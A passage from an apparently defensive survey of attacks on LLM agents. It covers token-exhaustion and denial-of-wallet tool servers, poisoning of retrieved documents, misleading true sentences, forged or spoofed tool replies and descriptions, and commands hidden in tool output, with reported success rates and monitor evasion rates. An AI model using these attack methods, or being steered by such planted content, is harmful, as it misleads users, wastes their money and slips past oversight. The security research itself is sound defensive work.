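An attack can also raise the cost of a task without changing the answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that eventually returns the correct result. Before that, it responds that the request is in progress and needs another call, and each call must include a long, useless list. If the agent shortens the list, the server requests a retry. The attacker changes only the text the agent sees, such as progress messages and descriptions of the tool's inputs.

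The test covered six models, including Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large. The attack produced 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per request. On one of the two benchmarks, Mistral Large normally needed 87 tokens but used 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76% to 96% of requests both ran long and ended in a correct answer, while 84% to 100% ended correctly with non-malicious tools. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines. Monitors that reviewed the agent's behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of cases, probably because each step looked like a required part of using the tool. The experiments ran in a simulator with one tool per task, so real costs could differ.

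Long tool results cost more than they first appear to, because many agents send their whole history back to the model at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, study attackers who exploit this, and they call the result denial of wallet. If the starting prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls, the total input is:

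N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

If an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt and each call adds 2,000 tokens to its context, ten calls use 100,000 input tokens in total and twenty use 400,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input. An attacker who controls an approved tool can therefore drive up token use by padding the tool's results and suggesting that the agent request another page.

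Zhang and colleagues tested six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Qwen-3-235B. In the worst session, total input reached 14,293 times the input of that session's first call. This ratio would exceed 1 even in a normal session, so it isn't comparable with the 658 above. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session.

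Most of that difference comes from how long the agent runs. When attacked and normal sessions both ran for four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%. Some models stopped early without any defence, but a company can't rely on this because results varied widely between repeated runs.

### What limits cost legitimate work

The obvious remedy is to limit steps, tokens, time or money. Zhang and colleagues combine four limits outside the model, on prompt size, prompt growth rate, the number of tool calls and total spending. The spending limit blocks further calls once the total passes a threshold, but it can't recover the cost of the call that crossed it. Together, the four limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays. Such protection seems to be rare in practice. Of 95 public tool-server code repositories that the team audited in full, 17 had at least one of the four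 kinds of limit, and only one repository limited spending.

A limit doesn't necessarily defeat an attack that preserves the correct answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that their tool server adapted to token and call limits by using up most of whatever the owner allowed. The owner knows the maximum loss but still pays it on every request. Limits can also interrupt legitimate work:

| Limit | Tested by | Measured cost |
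|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of tool calls in a row | Zhang and colleagues | Interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps |
| $0.10 of spending per task | Zhang and colleagues | Interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate workflows, each with nine of ten milestones complete |
| Deleting earlier tool results | Zhang and colleagues | Only 2 of 12 tasks that needed those results succeeded |
| 30 seconds per guardrail check, then block | Zhou, Wang and colleagues | Under attack, blocked 34 of 55 actions |
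| 30 seconds per guardrail check, then allow | Zhou, Wang and colleagues | Under attack, 17 checks timed out, and the agent submitted a payment without review |

The two timeout policies show the same trade-off as the update agent's outage rule. With no attack, the web agent completed 5 of 10 shopping tasks. Under attack, it completed 3 if timed-out checks blocked the action and 6 if they allowed it. Allowing the action gives a higher completion count only because the guardrail had also been blocking some legitimate actions.

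More flexible limits do less harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed cap on tool calls with one that depended on how fast the agent's history was growing. Combined with the other limits, the new cap still stopped all 41 attacks, and it interrupted none of the 60 long workflows. Replacing old tool results with short factual summaries preserved 10 or 11 successes out of 12, depending on the model provider. When they released more money after a task passed verified milestones, 22 of 24 workflows finished, compared with 13 under the fixed $0.10 limit. However, this scheme could spend up to $0.16, so the extra money may explain the improvement.

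*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds limits into the structure of the task. A trusted controller outside the model follows a fixed plan of subtasks and gives each one a token budget that it never renews. It starts the next subtask only after confirming in the company's own records that the previous one is complete. Retries draw on a separate shared pool, so an attacker can't get the agent a new budget by causing errors.

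When a tool returned the largest oversized result in tests with Qwen3.8-Flash, the system used 77% fewer tokens than an agent with the same plan but no such limits. The saving was 23% under the heaviest attack that repeatedly padded the agent's history, and 5% under the largest number of repeated errors. With no attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks. Under the heaviest padding attack, the protected agent completed 43% and the unprotected one 57%, so the defence saved money but also helped the attacker stop the agent from working. The method also needs tasks that a company can plan in advance and records that show when each part is done, so it suits a refund or a booking better than open-ended research.

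These limits count tokens, calls, seconds or dollars, and none of them checks whether an answer is true. A forged "clean" result from the update agent's scanner takes one call and a few tokens, so it would not exceed them. Bounded autonomy comes closest to checking the answer because it consults company records, but those records can show only that the agent approved an update, not that the file was safe.

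### When denial changes what the agent believes

Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is stealthier than a wrong answer because it makes no claim that someone can check, and because language models refuse so often that one more refusal attracts little attention. The argument is weaker when the refusal gives a reason. If a system says its documents don't contain the answer, a person or another program can read them to check. In the jamming experiments, the four documents besides the attacker's were genuine and had usually been enough to answer the question.

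Refusals can also distort a larger conclusion. Suppose an agent assessing a vendor asks ten questions and an attacker jams only the two about security complaints. The agent gets eight favourable answers and two replies of "I don't know". If its summary omits the two unanswered questions, the vendor looks better than it should, even though every statement is true.

The update agent faces the same problem with a blocked warning feed. Suppose again that 10% of updates are infected, and that the feed flags 80% of infected updates and no good ones. When the feed works and shows no warning, the chance of infection falls to about 2.2%. The agent approves the update, because approval is worthwhile below 4.8%. If an attacker blocks the feed and the agent treats the silence as "no warnings", it still puts the risk at 2.2% when it is 10%. An agent that records the feed as unreachable would keep its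 estimate at 10% and hold the update.

A more selective attacker might block the feed only when it is about to flag something. If the feed also fails by accident 1% of the time, it will be down for about 80% of infected updates and 1% of good ones, so an update affected by an outage has a 90% chance of being infected. The feed is still up 91% of the time, so it may look merely unreliable to a defender who records only how often outages happen. The defender should also record which items each outage affects.

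Changing the tone of a document can push an agent towards either goal. *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite documents before the agent retrieves them, without adding any commands. The "analysis paralysis" style presents the subject as disputed, incomplete or in need of expert confirmation, however clear the facts are, so the agent keeps checking. The "haste" style suggests complete consensus, so the agent stops checking too soon. Shahriar and colleagues, crediting Zhou and Wang, report that paralysis raised token costs by up to 194% and haste lowered accuracy by roughly 22%. A malicious tool server caused a much larger, 658-fold increase in costs, but this attack only requires getting a document into the collection the agent searches. The rewriting can also change more than tone, since the statement that experts disagree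 is a factual claim and can be false.

The limits meant to contain an exhaustion attack can also help it create a false belief. In the multi-agent tests by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, a guardrail that had used up its token budget let through malicious content it would normally have blocked, and the rest of the system treated the unfinished check as a pass. A check that runs out of time or tokens should count as an abstention.

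## Poisoning the documents an agent retrieves

An attacker who can add a document to the collection an agent searches can make the agent refuse to answer or, by wording the document differently, make it give an answer the attacker chose. Researchers usually test this on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the basic set-up in which software fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them.

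### The two conditions a poisoned document must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the poisoned document for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it.

As in the jamming experiments, the system usually chooses which documents to fetch by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (its embedding), and texts with related content get similar numbers. The system scores every document by how closely its embedding matches the question's, then passes the k highest-scoring documents to the language model. This is called top-k retrieval, and k is usually 5 or 10 in the experiments below.

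Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the update agent asks whether a new driver is safe, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). One common score multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, so it doesn't depend on whether the document is true. A vendor notice at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a forum post about printer paper at (1, 0) scores 0.6. A document that repeated the question would have the same embedding as the question and score 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, higher than the vendor notice.

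A copy of the question is easily retrieved but contains nothing that would change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each poisoned text from two parts. The first part makes the whole text resemble the question, and the second is a passage that makes a model give the false answer when it is the only text the model is given. An attacker who knows the embedding model can tune the first part, and one who doesn't can use the question itself, as in the blocker documents.

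### From five documents to one

Zou and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on three sets of questions. Natural Questions has factual questions answered from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several documents, and MS-MARCO has web-search questions. The attacker could neither read the document collection nor query the model. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. With five poisoned texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions.

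However, the system read only five documents per question, so the attacker's five could be the only ones it read. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test measures whether a model follows documents that all agree, and shows little about how it handles conflicting evidence. A real attacker may also struggle to get five documents into a collection unnoticed.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one poisoned document per question. The document describes the correct answer as an outdated claim that many sources still repeat, and presents the false answer as confirmed by newer data. Genuine documents that give the correct answer then look outdated.

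CorruptRAG has two versions. The first fills in a fixed template. In the second, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, and the attacker repeats the rewriting until a test model gives the false answer. The rewritten version is meant to also affect related questions. For example, if a template document gives the wrong century in answer to "What century do we live in?", the system may still correctly say no when asked whether we live in that century. The attacker needs the correct answer to write either version, but can usually get it by asking the system before the attack.

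Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, also used one document, but theirs explains why the answer supposedly changed. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that now endorse the false answer. Against the update agent, an attacker could use a notice that says a driver used to be unsafe, describes a fictitious re-examination, and lists the security bodies that supposedly cleared it.

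Lu and colleagues tested five attacks on 100 questions from each of three datasets, limiting each attack to one document per question. An attack succeeded if a judging model decided that the system had adopted the false answer and had not given it before the attack. The four target models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets in Natural Questions, 74% to 80% in HotpotQA and 61% to 63% in MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, reduced from five documents to one, succeeded on only 22% to 46% across the datasets.

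The MS-MARCO results show that the two conditions can pull apart:

| Attack, one document per question | Questions for which the system fetched any poisoned document | Attack success, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 83% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 83% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain, which builds a chain of false evidence | 77% | 53–61% |
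| ToxicRAG | 66% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's documents were the easiest to fetch but often failed to persuade the model. ToxicRAG seems to have failed mostly at retrieval, since its success rate was nearly as high as its fetch rate. The comparison is rough because the fetch rate includes poisoned documents written for other questions, and each result comes from a single run.

ToxicRAG's high scores on the other two datasets also came from unusually small collections. The Natural Questions collection had only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of it was poisoned. The MS-MARCO collection had 9,139 genuine passages, and about 1% of it was poisoned. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues enlarged the HotpotQA collection to as many as 100,000 genuine documents, and ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG's template version.

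Success rates for the same attack can differ a lot between studies. On Natural Questions, the rewritten CorruptRAG document succeeded 95% of the time in the original tests, 73% to 77% in Lu and colleagues' tests, and 83% against the simplest system Korn tested. The model, the collection, the number of documents fetched and the definition of success all differed between studies, so a defender can't take any of these figures as the rate for their own agent.

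These attackers also knew the target question in advance. The update agent asks nearly the same question about every release, so an attacker could predict its wording fairly easily. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that 31 of 64 attack papers had broader targets, such as any future question about a chosen topic or the theft of records the attacker could not name beforehand. Only 2 of 56 defence papers addressed such targets.

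### Spreading one claim over several documents

A single persuasive document has to contain the whole false claim, which a reviewer could find. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divided the claim among five documents. Each was a paragraph of about 120 words, of which only 19 to 29 supported the false answer. One emphasised details that made the false answer more plausible, another linked the question to related ideas, a third blurred the difference between the right and wrong answers, a fourth treated the false answer as background knowledge, and the fifth supported it more openly.

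The researchers tested 108 combinations of dataset, search method, number of documents fetched, database arrangement and answering model, and estimated how much each factor changed the attack success rate. Fetching five documents instead of two raised the rate by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the pieces could reach the model together. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout, which abstained more often, raised it by 8.8 points.

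Adding a clean second database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points, but then poisoning that database too raised it by 11.0 points. On these averages, the success rate is 2.6 points higher with two poisoned databases than with one. The second database in this experiment was a copy of the first, so it added no independent evidence.

This attack goes back to using five documents per question in exchange for concealment. Pereira and colleagues scored how visibly each document promoted the false claim, and most text from their attack counted as normal, unlike text from an earlier, more direct attack. However, their score gives the most points for stating the false answer outright, which the attack was designed to avoid. The result therefore shows that the documents met their design goal, but a detector built on other signals might do better.

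### How the system's design changes the result

Most of these attacks targeted a system that searches once and then answers, whereas an agent can search again, open a document and compare sources. Korn tested whether this helps against poisoning by putting one poisoned document per question into a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The test used 921 questions for which a normal search found correct evidence in its top ten results, and every system used GPT-5-mini.

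The simple system passed ten passages to the model at once. The agentic system let the model search any number of times and open individual documents. The debate system gave each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, had the copies argue, and had another copy write the final answer. The recursive system collected every passage from each Wikipedia article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages, and had the model write code to sort and compare them.

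Korn used two kinds of poisoned document, a plain passage that stated the false answer and a rewritten CorruptRAG document. The success rates below cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the poisoned document. Korn's counts of wrong answers and non-answers can also be used to calculate a drift rate for CorruptRAG over all 921 questions, with hedged replies treated as abstentions.

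| System | Correct with no attack | Success of plain passage | Success of CorruptRAG | Drift rate with CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 81% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 36% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 30% |

The agentic system resisted plain false passages well, probably because further searches turned up genuine documents that agreed with one another. CorruptRAG still fooled it on more than two-fifths of the questions, and most of the attack's advantage over a plain passage came from its wording. The agent repeated some of the attack's language about outdated sources in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the simple system. Korn suggests that repeated searching gives an agent more chances to pick up the attacker's framing. The agentic system was also slower, taking a median of 11.0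 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the simple system.

Korn counted the attack on the debate system as successful on 51.9% of all questions but recorded only 14 wrong answers, so nearly all the successes must have been replies that mentioned the false answer without settling on it. The drift rate was low because the system hedged or gave no answer 72% of the time under attack. It did so 41% of the time even with no attack, perhaps partly because of differences from the original debate design. A company that adopted this version would have fewer false beliefs to worry about, but its agent would often fail to give a clear answer even when no one was attacking it, which is much of what a denial attack aims to achieve.

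The recursive system had the lowest attack success rate, but it was slow, with a median time of 79.5 seconds. Korn's experiment doesn't show why fewer attacks succeeded. Using code to compare passages may be a better way to handle conflicts, or one false document may matter less among 2,600 than among ten. If the second explanation is right, an attacker could respond by adding more documents. Pereira and colleagues found that fetching more text helps an attacker whose claim is spread over several documents.

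An agent working with private or very recent information may do worse than these figures suggest. GPT-5-mini could have learned many of the Wikipedia answers during training, and Korn kept only questions for which the search found good evidence. The update agent may have just one genuine notice about a new release, and its model will have learned nothing about that release in training. The poisoned documents were also not designed against any particular system, so an attacker who knew how the agent searches might do better.

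### Misleading an agent with a true sentence

All the attacks above depend on false claims somewhere in the collection. The one-relation attack from *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* needs only a true sentence that weakens the agent's inference from a piece of evidence to its conclusion.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed a function that displayed log entries on a web page and correctly called it vulnerable, because someone could hide a script in the log. The attacker then added a note that one step of the function stayed within its allotted memory, which was true but irrelevant to the vulnerability. Luna changed its answer to safe and reported 98% confidence.

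To find such sentences, the attacker has a language model list the inferences that lead to the correct answer. The model picks one that matters to the verdict and that the source gives some reason to qualify. It then writes up to ten sentences that qualify this inference, none of which states the wrong answer. The attacker can try them on the target one at a time and keep the first that works, or choose one without feedback.

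The paper proves when one sentence is enough to change an agent's answer in a simplified model, where each possible answer gets a score and each inference adds points. Suppose the update agent gives "infected" 7 points and "clean" 5. The inference "the scanner raised an alarm, so the file is infected" supplies 4 of the 7 points. A true note about the scanner's last false alarm weakens this inference by 60%, which removes 2.4 points. This is more than the 2-point lead, so "infected" falls to 4.6 and the agent chooses "clean".

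The answer changes if the inference's contribution, multiplied by the largest fraction of it that a true sentence can remove, is greater than the lead. If an inference gives points to both answers, its contribution is the difference. Here the note can remove 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, which is more than the lead of 2. If it could remove only 40% of the inference, that would be 1.6 points and the agent would still hold the file. Removing all of a 1-point inference would not change the answer either. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to reverse, although nobody can read such scores directly from a real model.

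### What the one-relation figures measure

The experiments used 1,000 questions about medical abstracts and 1,000 code functions, half of them vulnerable. The 18 target models were eight proprietary ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 families and ten open-weight ones from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote all the sentences. The averages given earlier (54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones) hide large differences:

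| Task and models | Correct with no attack | Success with the first sentence tried | Success with the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, proprietary | 71.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Medical, open-weight | 64.9% | 25.8% | 66.8% |
| Code, proprietary | 64.0% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Code, open-weight | 54.4% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

Best-of-ten scoring counts an attack as a success if any of the ten sentences changes the answer. This is a fair measure for an attacker who can test sentences on the same model beforehand. An attacker with a single attempt would do much worse, because the first sentence succeeds about 21% of the time against proprietary models and 43% against open-weight ones.

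The researchers also had Luna choose a sentence without seeing any responses from the target. When Luna was also the target, the attack succeeded on 36.6% of medical questions and 32.0% of code functions, down from 59.6% and 57.6% with feedback. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 26.8% and 20.5%. Across eight open-weight models, they ranged from 27.9% to 56.7% on medical questions and from 45.4% to 83.1% on code.

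The success rates also exclude questions the model got wrong before the attack. This avoids counting existing mistakes as successes, but it makes the rates higher than the share of all questions on which the attack succeeded. Luna initially answered 735 of the 1,000 medical questions correctly, and the best-of-ten attack overturned 438 of those answers, which is 59.6% of the correct answers but 43.8% of all questions.

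This scoring has a bigger problem on the code task, where always guessing "safe" would be right half the time and the open-weight models averaged only 54.4%. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified 31 of the 500 vulnerable functions and called nearly all the others safe. The attack overturned 92.4% of its initially correct answers, but this mostly meant changing "safe" to "vulnerable" in a model that could barely tell the two apart. The open-weight results are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead a competent code reviewer.

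Some answers also change when the added sentence contains no attack. In a smaller test with 100 cases per task, the researchers gave Luna up to three tries with a neutral restatement of the evidence. The restatements changed 11% of its correct medical answers and 28% of its correct code answers, while the one-relation attack changed 55% and 37%. The medical difference is large, but the code difference could be due to chance.

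Greater ability at the task didn't reliably protect a model. Phi-4-mini's reasoning version answered 66.3% of medical questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary version, but its best-of-ten attack success rate was also higher (80.5% against 58.2%). All five reasoning-oriented models were easier to mislead on medical questions than their ordinary versions, though the two Phi reasoning models were somewhat harder to mislead on code.

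### When several models discuss the same evidence

The researchers also tested whether a team of models could correct the error. Three models (Luna, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) read the same attacked evidence and answered separately. They then saw one another's reasons and answered again, and the majority answer became the team's. The test used only cases that all three had answered correctly before the attack and in which the added sentence had fooled Luna.

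The researchers selected 464 cases so that the team's first majority was right in half and wrong in half, which set the starting error rate at 50.0%. After the discussion, 55 of the 232 correct teams had become wrong and only 11 of the 232 wrong teams had become right, so the error rate rose to 59.5%. No comparison group reconsidered without talking, so the discussion may not have caused all of the increase.

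All three models had read the misleading sentence, so their discussion added no new evidence. In Korn's debate system, only one of the ten copies started with the poisoned passage, and the result was mostly indecision.

### What checking each document can catch

The simplest check is a perplexity filter, which flags strange text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences. In one HotpotQA test, the filter raised no false alarms and caught every document from BadRAG and Phantom, two attacks activated by trigger words. But it missed 96% of PoisonedRAG documents written without knowledge of the embedding model. It missed only 18% of CorruptRAG documents made from a template, but 71% of those a language model had rewritten to read more smoothly.

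In the benchmark results Korn reports for rewritten CorruptRAG documents on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence. The perplexity filter made no difference, and paraphrasing lowered the rate to 83%. InstructRAG, which limits the influence of misleading documents at the answering stage, lowered it by 26 points. The benchmark also found that systems built on Claude models resisted poisoning much better than others. Xu and colleagues say more generally that many defences still look for anomalies, while attackers now write fluent documents that suit the collection.

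Fact-checking can catch a fluent lie if the checker has a source that the attacker hasn't written to. For example, the checker could contact the institutions named in a ToxicRAG document and find that they never endorsed the claim. A checker that searches the same poisoned collection may find the lie again. A checker that relies on a model's training can't easily reject a claim that the facts have recently changed, because genuine updates read the same way. When an attacker spreads a falsehood over five documents, some of them only hint at it, so checking each document separately may not turn up a false statement.

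True but misleading sentences are even harder to detect. In the one-relation study, Luna checked whether the source supported each sentence that had fooled it and, in a separate test, whether anything in the full input looked suspicious. Of these sentences, 83.1% on medical questions and 90.9% on code passed the first check and escaped the second. The support check rejected 11.9% of the medical sentences and 4.2% of the code ones, so not every "truthful" sentence was fully supported. The second check also flagged about a quarter of the clean medical inputs. Luna had written the sentences as well, so an unrelated checker might do better.

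*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* proposes a further check on any sentence that changes a verdict. A verifier would check whether the sentence is supported and, separately, whether all the evidence together justifies the new verdict. For the update agent, the note about last month's false alarm would pass the first test but fail the second unless something connected that false alarm to the current file. The proposal is untested, and a verifier that always kept the original verdict would also reject genuine corrections.

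## False tool responses and false memories

An attacker who can't get a document into an agent's collection may still be able to falsify the agent's tool responses. The update agent can compare a forum post with a vendor notice, but it has only one scanner and sees only the scanner's reply. If it saves a false reply in its notes, that reply can affect decisions it makes months later.

### Why agents believe their tools

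Agents use tools to get information the model doesn't have, so an agent that doubted every tool response would gain little from them. *Tool-Mediated Belief Injection*, a study by the security company AIM Intelligence, suggests that training increases agents' trust in tools by teaching models to be wary of users' requests but to treat tool output as fact.

It is less clear that agents believe a tool's reply more than the same words from elsewhere. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave six models false content in three forms and measured how often it ended up in the final answer:

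| False content | As a tool reply | As information from the user | As retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries by a second model | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Output of a program the agent ran | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only the program output was much more convincing when presented as a tool reply. A model may do a calculation itself when someone else gives it the answer, but skip it when the answer comes from a program it has just run. The three forms also differed in which tools the model could use, so presentation may not explain the whole gap.

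In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and allowed it to abstain. The model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. It never adopted one from its own earlier statements. In a third experiment, the user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. The model then adopted the false code in 60 of 60 trials when the code was in ordinary text and in 57 of 60 when it was in a tool result. Being told to consult a record may therefore matter more than the channel the record arrives through, although Bronder tested only one model on one artificial task.

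### Where a reply can become false

The scanner itself may be malicious, or an attacker may have taken over the server it runs on. Someone may also alter the reply on its way to the agent. Even an uncompromised scanner can return bad data, for example if an attacker has tampered with the list of known malware it uses. Of these cases, a signature on the reply would reliably expose only alteration in transit.

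A tool can also be wrong without an attacker's involvement. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested this with a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. It reports that agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and that stronger models did so more completely, even when they had better alternatives of their own.

### Choosing the wrong tool

An attacker can also get an agent to pick a malicious tool over a genuine one that does the same job. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) automates writing descriptions for this purpose. The method starts by rewriting a genuine tool's description several times. A stand-in agent chooses between the tools for sample requests, and a second model revises the malicious description using examples of versions that won and lost. It also tries to keep perplexity low so the text reads naturally.

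Agents chose the malicious tool 83.23% of the time on average. The rate reached 92.13% on GPT-5, which the attackers hadn't used while refining the descriptions. Five detectors of malicious tools flagged at most 4.25% of the descriptions, probably because they contained no obvious orders such as "always choose this tool". Participants in a user study found the descriptions less suspicious than those from other attacks.

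These rates measure tool selection, not whether the agent would believe a false reply. A malicious tool could return the correct answer while secretly stealing data, and an agent that correctly picks its usual scanner can still receive a forged "clean" result. A list of approved tools would block an unknown scanner but not a false reply from an approved one.

### Commands hidden in tool replies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran 2,000 attacks on agents built on ten models, using real tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Four of the attack types work through what a tool returns:

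| Attack | What the tool returns | Average success | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User impersonation | A message posing as the user, with an urgent new task | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| False error | An invented error, with an order the agent must follow to get its result | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| Retrieval injection | A poisoned document containing an order, relayed by an honest tool | 20.00% | 30.00% |
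| Tool transfer | A false notice that another tool has replaced this one | 53.75% | 75.00% |

The first three attacks plant commands. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the command, and the researchers checked for effects such as an altered file. Results varied greatly between models. For example, false errors worked 85.25% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.1, and user impersonation worked 91.80% of the time on GPT-4o mini. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

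Tool transfer comes closest to planting a false fact. The researchers tested it only together with a second attack, in which the replacement tool requests information it doesn't need. The second attack alone succeeded against GPT-5 98.75% of the time, so the combined rate of 75.00% suggests that GPT-5 accepted the false notice in roughly three-quarters of cases. GPT-5 almost always ignored commands in a malicious tool's replies, but apparently it would still accept a false statement in one.

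The benchmark also records a failed attack when the agent believes the false error but ignores the order and gives up, even though an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent would have succeeded. A plain message that the scanner is down would be enough to make the update agent put every update on hold.

### False facts in tool replies

Yang and colleagues' main experiments tested 14 models on false facts that came without commands. In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions while the researchers altered the search results, for instance by replacing the current German chancellor's name with a former chancellor's. Agents gave the false answer 68.0% of the time on average. The rate fell to 36.9% for invented names or implausible numbers, and to 12.6% for answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor.

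It is reasonable for a model to believe a search tool when it doesn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, which covers only questions the model had answered correctly without tools. This rate was 56.4% for search, 26.8% for summaries by a second model and 33.5% for program output. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time, and their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%.

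Some models gave the false answer even after noticing the problem. When the larger Qwen3 reasoning model adopted a false program result, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and the correct value in 64.2%. Across the search and program tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of three models could tell false program results from correct ones almost perfectly, though this information often didn't change the models' answers.

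Telling agents to verify conflicting replies with further tool calls slightly reduced adoption of false replies, from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for program output, with almost no loss of accuracy when tool results were genuine. Telling them to compare replies with prior knowledge cut the search figure further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

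### A false reply compared with no reply

Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared false tool replies with missing ones in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026). They kept the agent's prompt, tools and settings the same and changed only what the tool returned. The scores below are out of 100. HotpotQA is scored by word overlap with the correct answer, and the other two tests by accuracy.

| Test and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
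|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| FEVER (checking claims), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, misleading evidence did far more damage than missing evidence. The same was true in the update agent's calculation, where the agent lost 9 points per update to silence and 20 to a forged "clean". Here, a model with missing evidence could fall back on its own knowledge, which was often good enough. A model asked about a newly released file would have no such knowledge.

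The misleading evidence in the two text tests came from the wrong pages, so much of it was irrelevant rather than false. With misleading passages related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, still well below its score of 22.3 with no evidence. The scores also treat a wrong answer and a failure to answer alike. They show that the agents became much less useful, but they don't measure the drift rate.

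### A false premise over a long conversation

A false reply can also influence the searches and conclusions that follow it. AIM Intelligence calls this tool-mediated belief injection. In its main test, a simulated user asked Claude Sonnet 4 for news about a company, and the search tool returned invented articles that mentioned leaked documents. When the user asked for more, the tool returned more extreme invented stories. By about the tenth turn, the model was making serious accusations against real people, although none of the user's questions was obviously malicious.

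AIM Intelligence gives no success rates and tested mainly one model, so the study shows only that this can happen. It also doesn't separate the effect of the first false premise from the effect of the new falsehoods that followed.

Experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues separate the effect of an early falsehood from that of a tool that keeps returning misleading evidence. In one condition, the agent received misleading evidence early on but could get correct evidence from later calls. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA in this condition, not far below the 44.8 it scored with correct evidence throughout. The early falsehood did some lasting harm, but most of the damage depended on the tool continuing to return misleading evidence. This is mildly encouraging for an agent with several independent sources, but the update agent goes back to the same scanner each time, so it may never see correct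 evidence.

An attacker can start with true replies instead. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that behaves normally while the agent tries it out, then does harm when the final request has a particular combination of settings. For example, the update agent's scanner might return accurate results in three trial scans and forge a result only when the agent has turned off a cross-check. Each message looks harmless, so a filter that reads messages one at a time would miss the attack.

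Yan and colleagues trained models to judge the final action in light of everything the tool had done before. The best one accepted 4.2% of malicious actions and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. They combined the two errors into one score:

100 − 2 × (% of malicious actions accepted) − 1.5 × (% of harmless actions rejected)

A guard that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, the lowest possible score. Their method scored 84.2 on tasks similar to its training data but only 56.9 on less familiar ones, so a company couldn't rely on it to recognise a new kind of malicious tool.

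### Components that predict what an action will do

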